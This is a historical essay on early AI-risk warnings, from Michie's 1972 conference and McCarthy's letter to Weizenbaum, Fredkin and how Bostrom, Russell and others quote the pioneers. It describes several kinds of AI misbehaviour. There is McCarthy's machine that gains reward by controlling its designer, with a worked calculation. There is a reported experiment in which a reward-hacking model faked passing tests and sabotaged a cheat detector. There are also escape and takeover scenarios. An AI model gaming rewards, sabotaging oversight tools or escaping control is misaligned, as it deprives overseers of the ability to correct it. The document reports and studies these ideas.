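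The reading Michie chose was narrow too. It included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine and a critical article by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, but also two technical papers that do not discuss social effects. Powell's list of the papers does not include Wiener's paper in Science. The best preparation was an essay by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh but did not attend. Gregory pointed out that important effects of a technology often start where nobody is looking. For example, the horse-drawn bus had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also argued that measuring outcomes could not settle whether a machine should act as a judge, because the question was a moral one.

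Green's outline of the discussions lists several risks:

- People might lose freedom by transferring decisions to machines.
- They might lose control of systems too complex to understand.
- Automatic networks that ran cities might disregard human values.
- Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs".
- It might also help a democracy tyrannise its citizens, through better ways of detecting, persuading and coercing them.
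- Countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it.

The group could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers into "mixed societies".

Michie's account in Nature focuses on cities. He expected ordinary engineering to put computers in charge of telephones, sewage, traffic, policing, banking and hospitals, and he expected those computers to later gain the ability to plan and decide. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. He suggested procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. Green's outline adds that the state might monitor access to large databases.

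This is a good list for 1972, though it differs from Good's. It doesn't include an intelligence explosion or a machine that resists being switched off. Most of the dangers could arise with machines much less capable than people, so there was little reason to wait for human-level AI, but the group decided to wait. They all signed a statement that called for no action. It said that "increasingly important social consequences" were already following from computers and automation, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree.

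Michie wanted more than this and asked for £4,000 for a two-year study by the same group, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed little support for the idea. He tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or people. By then he was looking outside the field, and he invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian, and Shirley Williams, a Labour minister. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would include it. According to Powell, most of his letters on the subject in these years went to Balfour, the banker.

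### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy, who had helped found the field with Minsky and now led AI research at Stanford, had doubted beforehand that the conference was worth holding. Powell found that he attended as a speaker, although the AI historian Margaret Boden wrote that he had refused to come. On 21 April 1972 McCarthy sent Michie a letter with eleven numbered points, setting out the position he would take.

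He begins by saying that people can probably make programs more intelligent than themselves in every way. He says nobody knows whether this will take five years or five hundred, because it depends on fundamental discoveries and perhaps on a genius like Newton or Einstein. He thinks robots and people are unlikely to live as equal partners, since a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers.

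McCarthy then explains why he is not alarmed. He thinks robots are unlikely to develop human goals such as freedom or power, because somebody would have to deliberately program such complicated motives. It is easier and better, in his view, to have machines tell people how to achieve a goal within given constraints. He is confident that people can devise safeguards to ensure they understand the consequences of taking a computer's advice. He also considers it unlikely that people will hand over decisions and get a nasty surprise, because AI should make the consequences of different policies clearer than they are now.

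His argument about motives counters stories in which robots rebel from pride or resentment, but not the one attributed to Minsky, in which the machine takes over only to finish its proof. Constraints would help only if their writers anticipate everything the machine might do. The advice is a safeguard only if it is honest and mentions the consequences that people would object to.

McCarthy regards the effect on human motivation as the largest unknown, since it is unclear what people would want to do if they had full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law. He thinks scientists should accept help from AI, though some might compare this to mountaineers taking a helicopter to the summit. He argues that humanity has too many urgent problems to give up any useful method, so if science is to become a game, it should do so later. He expects applications of existing AI to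 matter less than the home computer terminal and the information services that would come with it, which was an excellent forecast for the next forty years.

He says policy on human-level AI can wait because by the time people understand intelligence well enough to produce it, they will know much more about the choices. He adds that they could also ask the machine. He ends by worrying that the conference attendees may just waste each other's time.

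Waiting makes sense if understanding comes early enough to act on before the machine is built. But McCarthy had just said that the machine might be five years away and that its successor would be far cleverer than people. A government that began to think about policy after a stroke of genius might have only one generation of computers to finish. He could answer that five years was very unlikely, but he doesn't say in the letter how unlikely.

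### The reward button

McCarthy's confidence depends on people reaching AI by working out what intelligence is and programming computers accordingly. He preferred this route and thought it the most likely to succeed. The alternative was to build a system that improves itself without anyone understanding the improvements, which he wrote might be dangerous if people did it without precautions. A machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button "may find it easier to do this by controlling him" than by giving him what he wants. He added that existing work of this kind was too primitive to be dangerous.

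In 1951 Turing had proposed that a schoolmaster train a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and had not treated them as a hazard. McCarthy saw that the machine could get rewards by controlling whoever holds the keys. Suppose the machine has 1,000 chances to earn a press of the pleasure key, and good work earns one 80% of the time. Working honestly brings it 800 presses on average. If it tries to control its designer, it gets all 1,000 if it succeeds and none if it fails. With a 1% chance of success, the attempt is worth 10 presses on average, so the machine does better to work. Once its chance of success passes 80%, it does better to try to take control. Its good behaviour while it is weak is therefore little evidence of how it will behave later.

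The example assumes that the machine aims at the button presses themselves. Training might instead leave it with habits that led to presses in the past, and it might never consider the button. Researchers would need experiments to find out which happens, and in 1972 nobody had a machine capable enough to try.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a related experiment. They gave an AI model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end a program early with a signal that made it look as if every test had passed. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave on other tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, including a tool to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

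Faking the test result is more like pressing the button oneself than like controlling the person who presses it. The sabotage is closer to McCarthy's sentence, because a weaker detector would leave people less able to withhold the reward. But the researchers had described the cheats to the model and chosen tasks that allowed them, so the 12% doesn't measure how often such sabotage happens in ordinary use. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. What a system learns from a reward seems to depend partly on how it interprets the reward, a complication absent from McCarthy's simple machine.

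McCarthy mentioned the danger in an aside about reward, a method he did not recommend. Reward now plays a large part in training the leading AI models, and nobody fully understands what they learn from it.

### Why did so little follow?

Powell's first explanation is money. In 1972 British AI researchers were awaiting a verdict from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had asked Lighthill for a survey to help the council decide which requests to support. Lighthill wanted the money to go to biomedical and industrial applications rather than to building robots, and he was especially critical of Michie's work. The council printed the survey the next year in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments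 from other scientists, including Michie. Bender (2026) writes that funders then cut British AI research back significantly.

Michie knew before the conference that the report was coming. In April 1971 he had described his subject to the foundation as "possible threats to man", such as unemployment and military dangers, and had planned to mention the researchers' social responsibility in the title. By June 1972 the title referred to social implications instead, and Green's outline gave roughly as much space to benefits as to risks. Powell thinks the threat to Michie's funding may have caused the change.

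The timing fits, but a conference that lists benefits as well as dangers is not very suspicious. The explanation also doesn't match how the people involved behaved. Michie had the most to lose from Lighthill's report, yet he kept trying to hold another meeting, while the Americans and Ito, who did not depend on the British council, lost interest. The report probably did some harm in another way. To a critic who thought the field had promised too much, a warning that its machines might take over would have sounded like one more exaggerated promise.

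A belief that human-level AI was far off explains more, and it fits both the poll and the statement the group signed. McCarthy gave the same reason in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memo he wrote in May 1973 for a meeting about American military funding. He wrote that progress had been "disappointingly slow" and that the problem was perhaps as hard as using DNA to make an artificial animal with chosen properties. He thought little could or should be done yet to keep AI from getting out of hand, because the methods ought to come from a better understanding of intelligence. He also thought nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, even in a war, so the main danger was that the "bad guys" would successfully use a controllable one.

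A government may build a machine that it wrongly believes it can control, particularly if it fears coming second, even though nobody gains from a machine they cannot control. If such machines are a long way off, that is a better reason not to pass laws than not to study the question. Good had argued that even a small chance of an early arrival deserved attention, and half of Michie's respondents would presumably have agreed that the risk was worth some study.

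Some of the group also expected AI to answer the policy questions itself. McCarthy proposed asking the machine how people should use it, and Green's outline suggests using computers to check new policies. That expectation gave them a reason to speed up research. But the plan, like Good's idea of asking an ultraintelligent machine how to control it, works only if people can already trust the machine.

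Powell concludes that the researchers were "disingenuous" when they said that 1972 was too early to speculate. They had speculated for five days about quite specific dangers. In Powell's view, they put off action because their funding was under threat and because they were already confident about the future their research would bring.

It is fair to call McCarthy inconsistent, but the evidence doesn't show that he was insincere. Powell attributes the phrase "too early to speculate" to him, but Powell's source is Boden, whose account of McCarthy's attendance Powell had just corrected. In his letter, McCarthy speculates freely and says that policy can wait, which is different from saying that it is too early to speculate. He said this privately to a colleague who wanted to hear the opposite, and repeated it a year later, so he very likely believed it.

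There was also some reason to wait before developing technical safeguards. Powell notes that researchers later largely abandoned the approach the group knew, in which people program the rules of reasoning, in favour of neural networks. Safeguards designed for the programs of 1972 might have been of little use for neural networks. But somebody could have begun on the rest of the group's list in 1972, because rules for auditing programs, limits on police use of databases and agreements between competing countries do not depend much on how a machine works inside.

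### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum criticized the field for a different reason. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation, and he was disturbed by how much people read into it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them.

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, set out the reasoning in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) as follows. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because no language can express some parts of human experience. It is therefore wrong to give computers work that requires understanding people and empathizing with them.

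Weizenbaum's argument applies even to an intelligent machine that stays under its owners' control and doesn't want power. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that his book sets no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He held that a computer would always be alien to some human concerns because it would learn from a different kind of life. A perfectly obedient computer therapist would satisfy someone who feared a takeover, but Weizenbaum would still object to it. He is closest to Wiener on handing decisions to machines, but Wiener mostly feared that a machine would decide badly, while Weizenbaum thought that handing over some decisions was wrong in itself.

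He feared that patients of a computer therapist would come to see themselves as objects. He compared them with surgeons, who need psychological distance to cut into living flesh and may end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He had no evidence from patients to support this prediction. Some people might feel less like objects with a machine that doesn't rush them than with a doctor who does.

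McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly, and the two men argued by computer message in April 1976. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy answered that people who can neither see nor hear have very different experience from others and still develop a similar view of the world. That is a weak counterexample, since they have human bodies and human families. He made a better argument that when a computer gives a bad answer because someone built wrong assumptions into it, the assumptions are at fault, not reason itself. McCarthy thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, so he was not defending any actual program. He feared that outsiders wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific research and that Weizenbaum was helping them. This fear may explain some of the field's reluctance to discuss dangers in public, though McCarthy did not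 say so.

Others found more to agree with. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, called the book a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Lederberg), which the New York Times Book Review accepted but apparently never printed. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory wanted to rescue the book's good points from what he called shrill accusations. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) agreed that a computer would make a poor psychiatrist or judge because it would share too little culture with its clients, though he considered this a technical judgement, not a moral one. He also insisted that people are responsible for anything a machine does, at least until they know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. But he thought it exceedingly unlikely that anyone could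 build intelligent programs without a deep theory of intelligence, and developers have since made considerable progress without one.

Buchanan's review is the most useful of the replies. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to give up projects with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee, and Buchanan objected that this described almost any research worth applying. He was also troubled that Weizenbaum thought a scientist should not have to give reasons for stopping. He asked how the public and its representatives could make informed decisions if scientists did not explain theirs. Buchanan preferred Wiener's policy of dividing the work between people and computers. He thought a competent manager should understand the basis of a program's decisions and be willing to override them, and that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning.

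Michie also reviewed the book, and accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy". Powell thinks the two had more in common than this suggests, because both worried about programs nobody could understand and about how computers affect people's idea of themselves. They met in a television debate that *Good Data Going Bad* (Tebbutt, 1984) called dreadful. Michie looked smug and kept interrupting, and Weizenbaum looked defeated. Tebbutt still thought Weizenbaum had a point, and retold one of his examples. In it, American aircraft illicitly bombed targets in Cambodia during the Vietnam War, and a computer replaced the coordinates with legitimate ones in Vietnam before passing the reports to the Pentagon. Everyone there believed the reports because they came from a computer, so its reputation for accuracy helped people hide the bombing. A program that could explain its reasoning would not have exposed this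 unless someone had asked for an explanation.

### Fredkin's colleagues

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, was more worried about machines taking control than anyone at Villa Serbelloni seems to have been. Pamela McCorduck recorded his remarks in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979). He expected that machines with independent goals would exist eventually, whatever people did, and thought it would be very hard to keep something a million times smarter than oneself as a slave. Once machines began to get smart, he expected them to make in hours the progress that had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. If this happened at Stanford, he said, the Stanford AI laboratory would take over the world, rather than the United States.

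Fredkin thought Weizenbaum was asking for the impossible. A five-dollar machine now outperformed one that had cost five million dollars twenty years before, so the price of computing had halved about once a year. He expected that a newspaper boy would soon be able to afford the hardware for AI, and no government could license that. So far he has been wrong, because the leading AI models need enormous numbers of expensive chips, which are easier to track than cheap hardware owned by individuals. Prices fell as he expected, but researchers found uses for far more computing than he had imagined.

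Fredkin also criticised McCarthy's plan to ask the machine for advice, because it assumes that the good guys build it first. Pulling the plug would not work either, because a clever machine could make sure that nobody wanted to, for instance by providing a cure for some disease. Fredkin concluded that people should continue the research in whatever way promised most for society as a whole, since somebody else would do it if they stopped. Each side in an arms race usually thinks that it is the good one, and he did not say how to tell which side is.

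Minsky told McCorduck that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would turn out to be a huge disaster. Fredkin said he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry the way he did. His colleagues were annoyed when he raised the subject and told him to wait until it was more obvious that intelligent machines were coming. He thought it would be too late by then. Some told him that he was right but that it would be "a great disservice to the world" to mention it. This is only Fredkin's account, and he does not name these colleagues, but it is better evidence for Powell's charge than anything Powell quotes from the conference, because they agreed with Fredkin about the danger and wanted him to keep quiet.

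## How have later writers on AI risk used the early warnings, and do they quote them fairly?

Edward Fredkin's colleagues told him to wait before talking about machines taking control, and most of the field didn't discuss the subject for about fifteen years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their sources, found that after about 1973 few experts discussed even human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. People mainly outside AI research began using the founders' warnings again in the 1990s.

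### How the subject came back

Vernor Vinge, the novelist whose *True Names* had carried Minsky's afterword, revived the subject in March 1993 with "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion and said that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

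Enthusiasts took up these ideas on mailing lists. The Extropians, who hoped that technology would let people overcome ageing and other human limits, started a list in 1991, and Eliezer Yudkowsky started another, SL4, around 2000. In his 2012 timeline, posted under the name lukeprog, Muehlhauser credits the Extropians' list with many ideas that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed in public.

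In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin with Good in 1965 and then mention Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. They say Good proposed that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter. Good's 1965 paragraph, however, describes machines designing other, better machines. In 1962 he had treated self-improvement as a separate case, because a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement.

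Bostrom also came to the subject through transhumanism, the movement that wants technology to transform human nature. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes his book *Superintelligence* as a response to ideas he met two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter in a 2025 book, says that he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and was writing about risks to humanity's whole future by 2001. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) then brought Good's paragraph to a much larger audience.

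Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, gave Wiener similar prominence in *Human Compatible* (2019). He quotes Wiener's sentence about putting the right purpose into a machine and calls the difficulty of doing so the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

### Handed down or found again?

Later writers clearly got the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, since they cite him and often use his words. The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz was already doing so in 1974, in a passage that lukeprog reprints. He says that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", or that the machine may make the human race redundant. The first claim is the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper with "may" added, and the second is another of Good's worries.

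Good made his argument about the off switch in a 1970 paper. Apparently no article cited it for what it says about superintelligence until 2012, when Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". Good's paper had been briefly famous because he let slip some details of his secret war work with Turing.

Vinge had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion another way. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought that over some years of his own time, the prisoner could surely offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Five years for the prisoner would be about two and a half minutes for the masters. Good's machine doesn't need such speed, because it recommends its own operators and gradually replaces them. Vinge cites Good's 1965 paper but not the 1970 one, and his mechanism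 is different, so he probably found the argument independently.

A missing citation is weak evidence that a writer was not influenced by the early warnings, because people also pick up ideas from conversation and novels. The Extropians agreed to keep their earliest discussions private, so outsiders cannot check who mentioned whom.

Muehlhauser had research assistants and was looking for early statements of this kind, yet the 35 works in his reference list include nothing by Wiener. He credits the idea that a machine might do harm by obeying its instructions to Jack Williamson's 1947 story about overprotective robots. The writers around Yudkowsky therefore seem to have shared Wiener's worry about purposes without having learned it from him. Pessimists Archive, whose newsletter collects old alarms about new technology, writes that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" today's warnings.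 That is true of Russell, who quotes Wiener, but it may not be true of the others.

One reader told lukeprog that the timeline was probably not worth the time it took. In reply, lukeprog said that history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach such conclusions independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but he found none. Later writers could have inherited everything useful from that literature or worked it out again. The timeline cannot show how often people reached the same idea independently, because it records each idea's first appearance and leaves out most of the repetitions.

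The founders also knew some of one another's ideas. Turing had discussed related ideas with both Good and Wiener, and Minsky used two of Wiener's cautionary tales.

### Did the pioneers ignore the risk?

Bostrom writes that the pioneers of AI "mostly did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI", as though imagining human-level machines had exhausted their capacity to speculate. He also writes that "for the most part" they "did not countenance the possibility that their enterprise might involve risk", and gave safety "no lip service—let alone serious thought". An endnote lists Wiener (in 1960), Fredkin, Good (from 1970) and Minsky (from 1984) as exceptions.

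Bostrom's claim about greater-than-human AI is wrong for most of the famous AI pioneers. Muehlhauser quotes Minsky in 1961: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." Minsky added that he believed Herbert Simon and his colleagues agreed. In a 1957 talk, Simon had predicted machines that could handle the whole range of problems the human mind had tackled, but he went no further. Without Minsky's remark, he would be Bostrom's best example.

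| Founder | Expected machines to surpass people? | Discussed a danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Yes, in 1951 | Yes, in 1951, without asking anyone to act |
| Wiener | In some abilities | Yes, in print from 1950 |
| Good | Yes, in 1959 | Yes, in 1959 |
| Minsky | Yes, in 1961 | Loss of control in 1966; at more length in 1984 |
| McCarthy | Thought it possible, in a 1972 letter | In the same letter, though he thought it manageable |
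| Shannon | Yes, by 1984 | Joked about it and seemed to welcome it |
| Samuel | Only as an unlikely exception | Yes, in 1960, in order to deny it |
| Simon | Yes, if Minsky was right | Not in his best-known forecasts |

McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon were three of the four men who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, and all three discussed machines that surpass people. Bostrom therefore can't be defended just by saying that Turing and Wiener never belonged to the field of AI. The endnote also omits Turing and dates Good's warning eleven years too late, since Good mentioned the extermination of humanity in the text he published in 1959.

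Bostrom's claim about risk is closer to the truth, because it depends on what counts as serious thought. Wiener spent years on the subject, and Michie organised a conference on it. The others mostly gave it a paragraph, a private letter or a joke. Bostrom's phrase "no lip service" is still too strong, given how many people in Michie's 1972 poll took the risk of a takeover seriously. His description may fit rank-and-file researchers better. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level machines would come, and authors who never raised that question had little occasion to discuss what would follow.

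Later writers who repeated the claim soon left out the exceptions. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 online guide to the book, summarises the passage by saying that early predictions "rarely considered whether it would pose a risk". A few years later, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, a forum post, assumed that the pioneers were indifferent and asked why. One explanation it suggested was that they had cared and the person asking did not know the history, which is a good part of the answer. A reply suggested that about the same share of AI writing concerned risk then as now, and that there is now a thousand times more writing. The reply offers no count, but a small early literature doesn't prove that people at the time cared less.

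### What the cuts change

Good called his ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Many people leave out the proviso when they quote him, which makes his claim unconditional. Vinge and Bostrom both include it. Good himself left it out when he repeated the phrase near the end of the same paper, so people who quote the short version aren't inventing anything, but they do hide a condition of his original claim.

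Shorter cuts can distort the meaning more. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, a set of study notes on AI safety, gives Good's proviso as "docile enough… to keep under control", leaving out the words "to tell us how". The shortened version makes a docile machine simply a controllable one. It loses the oddest part of Good's plan, which is that people don't know how to control the machine and have to ask it.

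Gizmodo ran an extract from James Barrat's book under a headline saying that a superintelligent machine may be the last thing people "ever invent". Good's 1965 sentence included the word "need", and he meant that people could stop inventing because the machine would do it for them. Without that word, the headline suggests that people may not survive to invent anything else. By 1998, Good would probably have accepted the headline anyway.

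Writers who quote Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, where he says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Bostrom omits it too, but he is explaining how an intelligence explosion might happen, and the opening has no bearing on that. The omission matters when a writer presents the 1965 paper as a warning, because readers will not guess that Good was urging people to build the machine soon. Quoting only the opening would also mislead them, because it leaves out his concern about keeping the machine under control.

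Later writers have quoted Turing's prediction least fairly. In the 1951 talk, he says that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" to explain why intellectuals would have plenty to do in trying to keep up. He then says that machines would not die and could train one another, and only then concludes that "at some stage therefore" people should expect machines to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

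lukeprog joins the remark about feeble powers to the one about control with an ellipsis, and stops before *Erewhon*. His heading for the entry is "Potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover". But Turing said that machines would quickly become cleverer than people, and put no speed on the takeover, which would come "at some stage". The cut brings the two events together. It also removes what Turing offered as support for "therefore", which was thin but was all he gave. Without *Erewhon*, readers lose the hint that he might have been thinking of people giving up control or might have been partly joking.

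Russell uses the same ellipsis in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He starts the quotation with a capital letter, so readers can't tell that it begins halfway through a sentence about what intellectuals would do all day. He cites Turing for the claim that people may lose control altogether. In the next sentence he explains that a capable machine with a fixed objective would acquire resources and defend itself against interference. Turing gave the machines no motive in his talk, but a reader could easily suppose that he had Russell's explanation in mind.

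These cuts mostly make Turing and Good sound more worried than they were when they wrote, but none of them reverses what either man believed. Turing did say that machines would take control, and Good did make safety a condition.

People often quote Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" without its context, but the short quotation is probably fair to him. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or dig 2 trenches in an hour, and a person can process 10 invoices or dig 1 trench. The machine is better at both, but each trench it digs means 50 fewer invoices processed, while each trench the person digs means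 only 10 fewer, so the person should do the digging. Simon could therefore have believed that machines would be able to do every job and still expected people to have work.

### Foresight or false alarm?

Russell and Bostrom cite the founders partly to show that the concern is old and that serious people held it. Pessimists Archive draws the opposite lesson from the same texts, saying that Wiener's prophecies failed as Butler's had and adding sarcastically that "this time - like last time - it is different". A reader replied below the post that the long history of these fears suggests they are well founded, and that machines are now close to human ability, which they never were in Wiener's day.

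Both of them infer too much from the age of the idea. A fear may last because it is reasonable or because people like frightening stories. A failed prediction counts against Wiener only if the conditions he set for it were met. He forecast that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment within a couple of decades, and he was wrong. His warning about putting learning machines in charge of nuclear weapons has not been tested, because nobody has done it.

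The newsletter also handles its evidence loosely. It says that "cybernetics" was Wiener's name for AI, though he used the word for a much wider subject. It includes his line about a "nominal victory on points" in its account of the 1949 newspaper essay, but the line comes from the 1960 paper in Science. And it presents Arthur Samuel as his era's equivalent of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who rejects the warnings.

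In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 essay, the psychologist Steven Pinker finds two conflicting themes in Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. One is dread of runaway technology. The other, which Pinker admires, is a defence of the open society, in which information about people's welfare feeds back and changes how they are governed. Pinker argues that societies with this kind of feedback can control machines too. He notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. He ends with Wiener's remark that the danger comes from "what man makes of" the machine.

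The accident figures are good evidence that people will make a technology safer when its failures are frequent, visible and small enough to survive. By 1960, however, Wiener feared a machine that acts too fast for criticism to reach it in time, so feedback would fail. Pinker quotes an earlier book, written when Wiener thought machines were too crude to take control by themselves. Pinker and Russell both quote him accurately, and they disagree partly because Wiener changed his mind.

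Pinker also calls the story of a machine that turns the universe into paper clips self-refuting, because it assumes that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. That is a fair objection to such an exaggerated story, but it does not address Wiener's worry about abdication, in which people hand over one decision at a time to machines that have passed their tests. Pinker also saw reason for calm in the inability of 2019's AI systems to do any stepwise or abstract reasoning, which is no longer true of the leading models.

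Historians object more generally to using old texts this way. In a 1969 essay, Quentin Skinner criticised scholars who search earlier writers for anticipations of later doctrines. He argued that they confuse a text's importance to them with what its author was doing when he wrote it. This criticism could apply to lukeprog, who files Williamson's 1947 story under "perverse instantiation", a phrase he takes from Bostrom's then unpublished book. He also finds a "treacherous turn", another of Bostrom's terms, in a 1977 novel about a program that fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

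Such labels do no harm in showing that an idea was available in 1947 or 1977, but they can mislead readers about what the author feared. A reader who finds Turing's prediction under a heading about rapid takeover would not guess that the passage is partly about professors' jobs. Bernardo Gonçalves's interpretation of Turing as making fun of intellectuals is useful for this reason, even if it goes too far.

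The timeline also leaves out the sceptics, a fault that Skinner's argument does not cover. One commenter called it cherry-picked for this reason, but could not name anyone when Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Samuel had done so in *Science* in 1960, in a reply to one of the best-known warnings.

### What is a founder's opinion worth?

Arguments about AI risk have often turned into arguments about who is entitled to speak. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post, criticizes articles that dismissed Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates because none of them was an AI researcher, and then quoted the same few unworried researchers. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's memoir, recalls people in the field dismissing Bostrom's book as "philosophy", and describes Russell as "a gold-star academic if ever there was one". An endorsement printed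 in *Human Compatible* contrasts Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Turing is useful to cite in such a dispute because he understood computers extremely well and still expected them to take control.

Wilks (2019), himself an AI researcher, suggests that anyone reading a frightening article about AI should ask whether the author knows the technology, and possibly whether he has hands-on experience of it. If not, the author may be no better a guide than H. G. Wells or Jules Verne. Wilks makes this point against Bostrom.

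Asking whether a critic has written a learning program is a sensible first test, but it gives an awkward result for Samuel and Wiener in 1960. It favours Samuel, who had written one when Wiener had not. Samuel was right about employment in the following two decades, but Wiener was right that a program can produce what nobody knowingly put into it, as Samuel's own results showed. Wilks allows that philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus did the field good by questioning its methods. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI badly informed, but judged it largely correct. If an outsider could see that the experts were wrong about how hard AI would be, an outsider might also see that they were wrong about its dangers.

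A list of worried founders can seem more convincing than it should. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that an expert would express worry 60% of the time if it is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. Each independent worried expert then multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Four of them raise the odds from 1:9 to about 5:9, a probability of 36%. If the four got the idea from one another and amount to one opinion, the probability is only 14%. If the four are independent, but there are also four equally independent unworried experts whom nobody quotes, counting all eight brings the probability back to 10%.

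The numbers are invented, but the founders' case has both faults. Turing and Good were colleagues who discussed the subject, and later writers rarely quote Samuel's or McCarthy's reasons for calm. Later writers' own opinions overlap even more. Of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from one close group of futurists who had met on the mailing lists or knew people who had.

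Expert authority can also be falsely reassuring. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to a critic of Bostrom, recalls that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about their own subject, which is a reason to discount worried experts as well as calm ones.

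The founders were poor at predicting machines they had not seen. In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. In 1976 he wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Good knew more about chess and computing than almost anyone, but he misjudged how the two were connected.

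His opinion on what today's neural networks will do therefore deserves little weight, as do Turing's and Samuel's. Their arguments deserve more, because readers can check them without trusting the author. Wiener's claim that a machine may satisfy its instructions and still defeat their purpose doesn't depend on how the machine works, and researchers have tested it on current systems.
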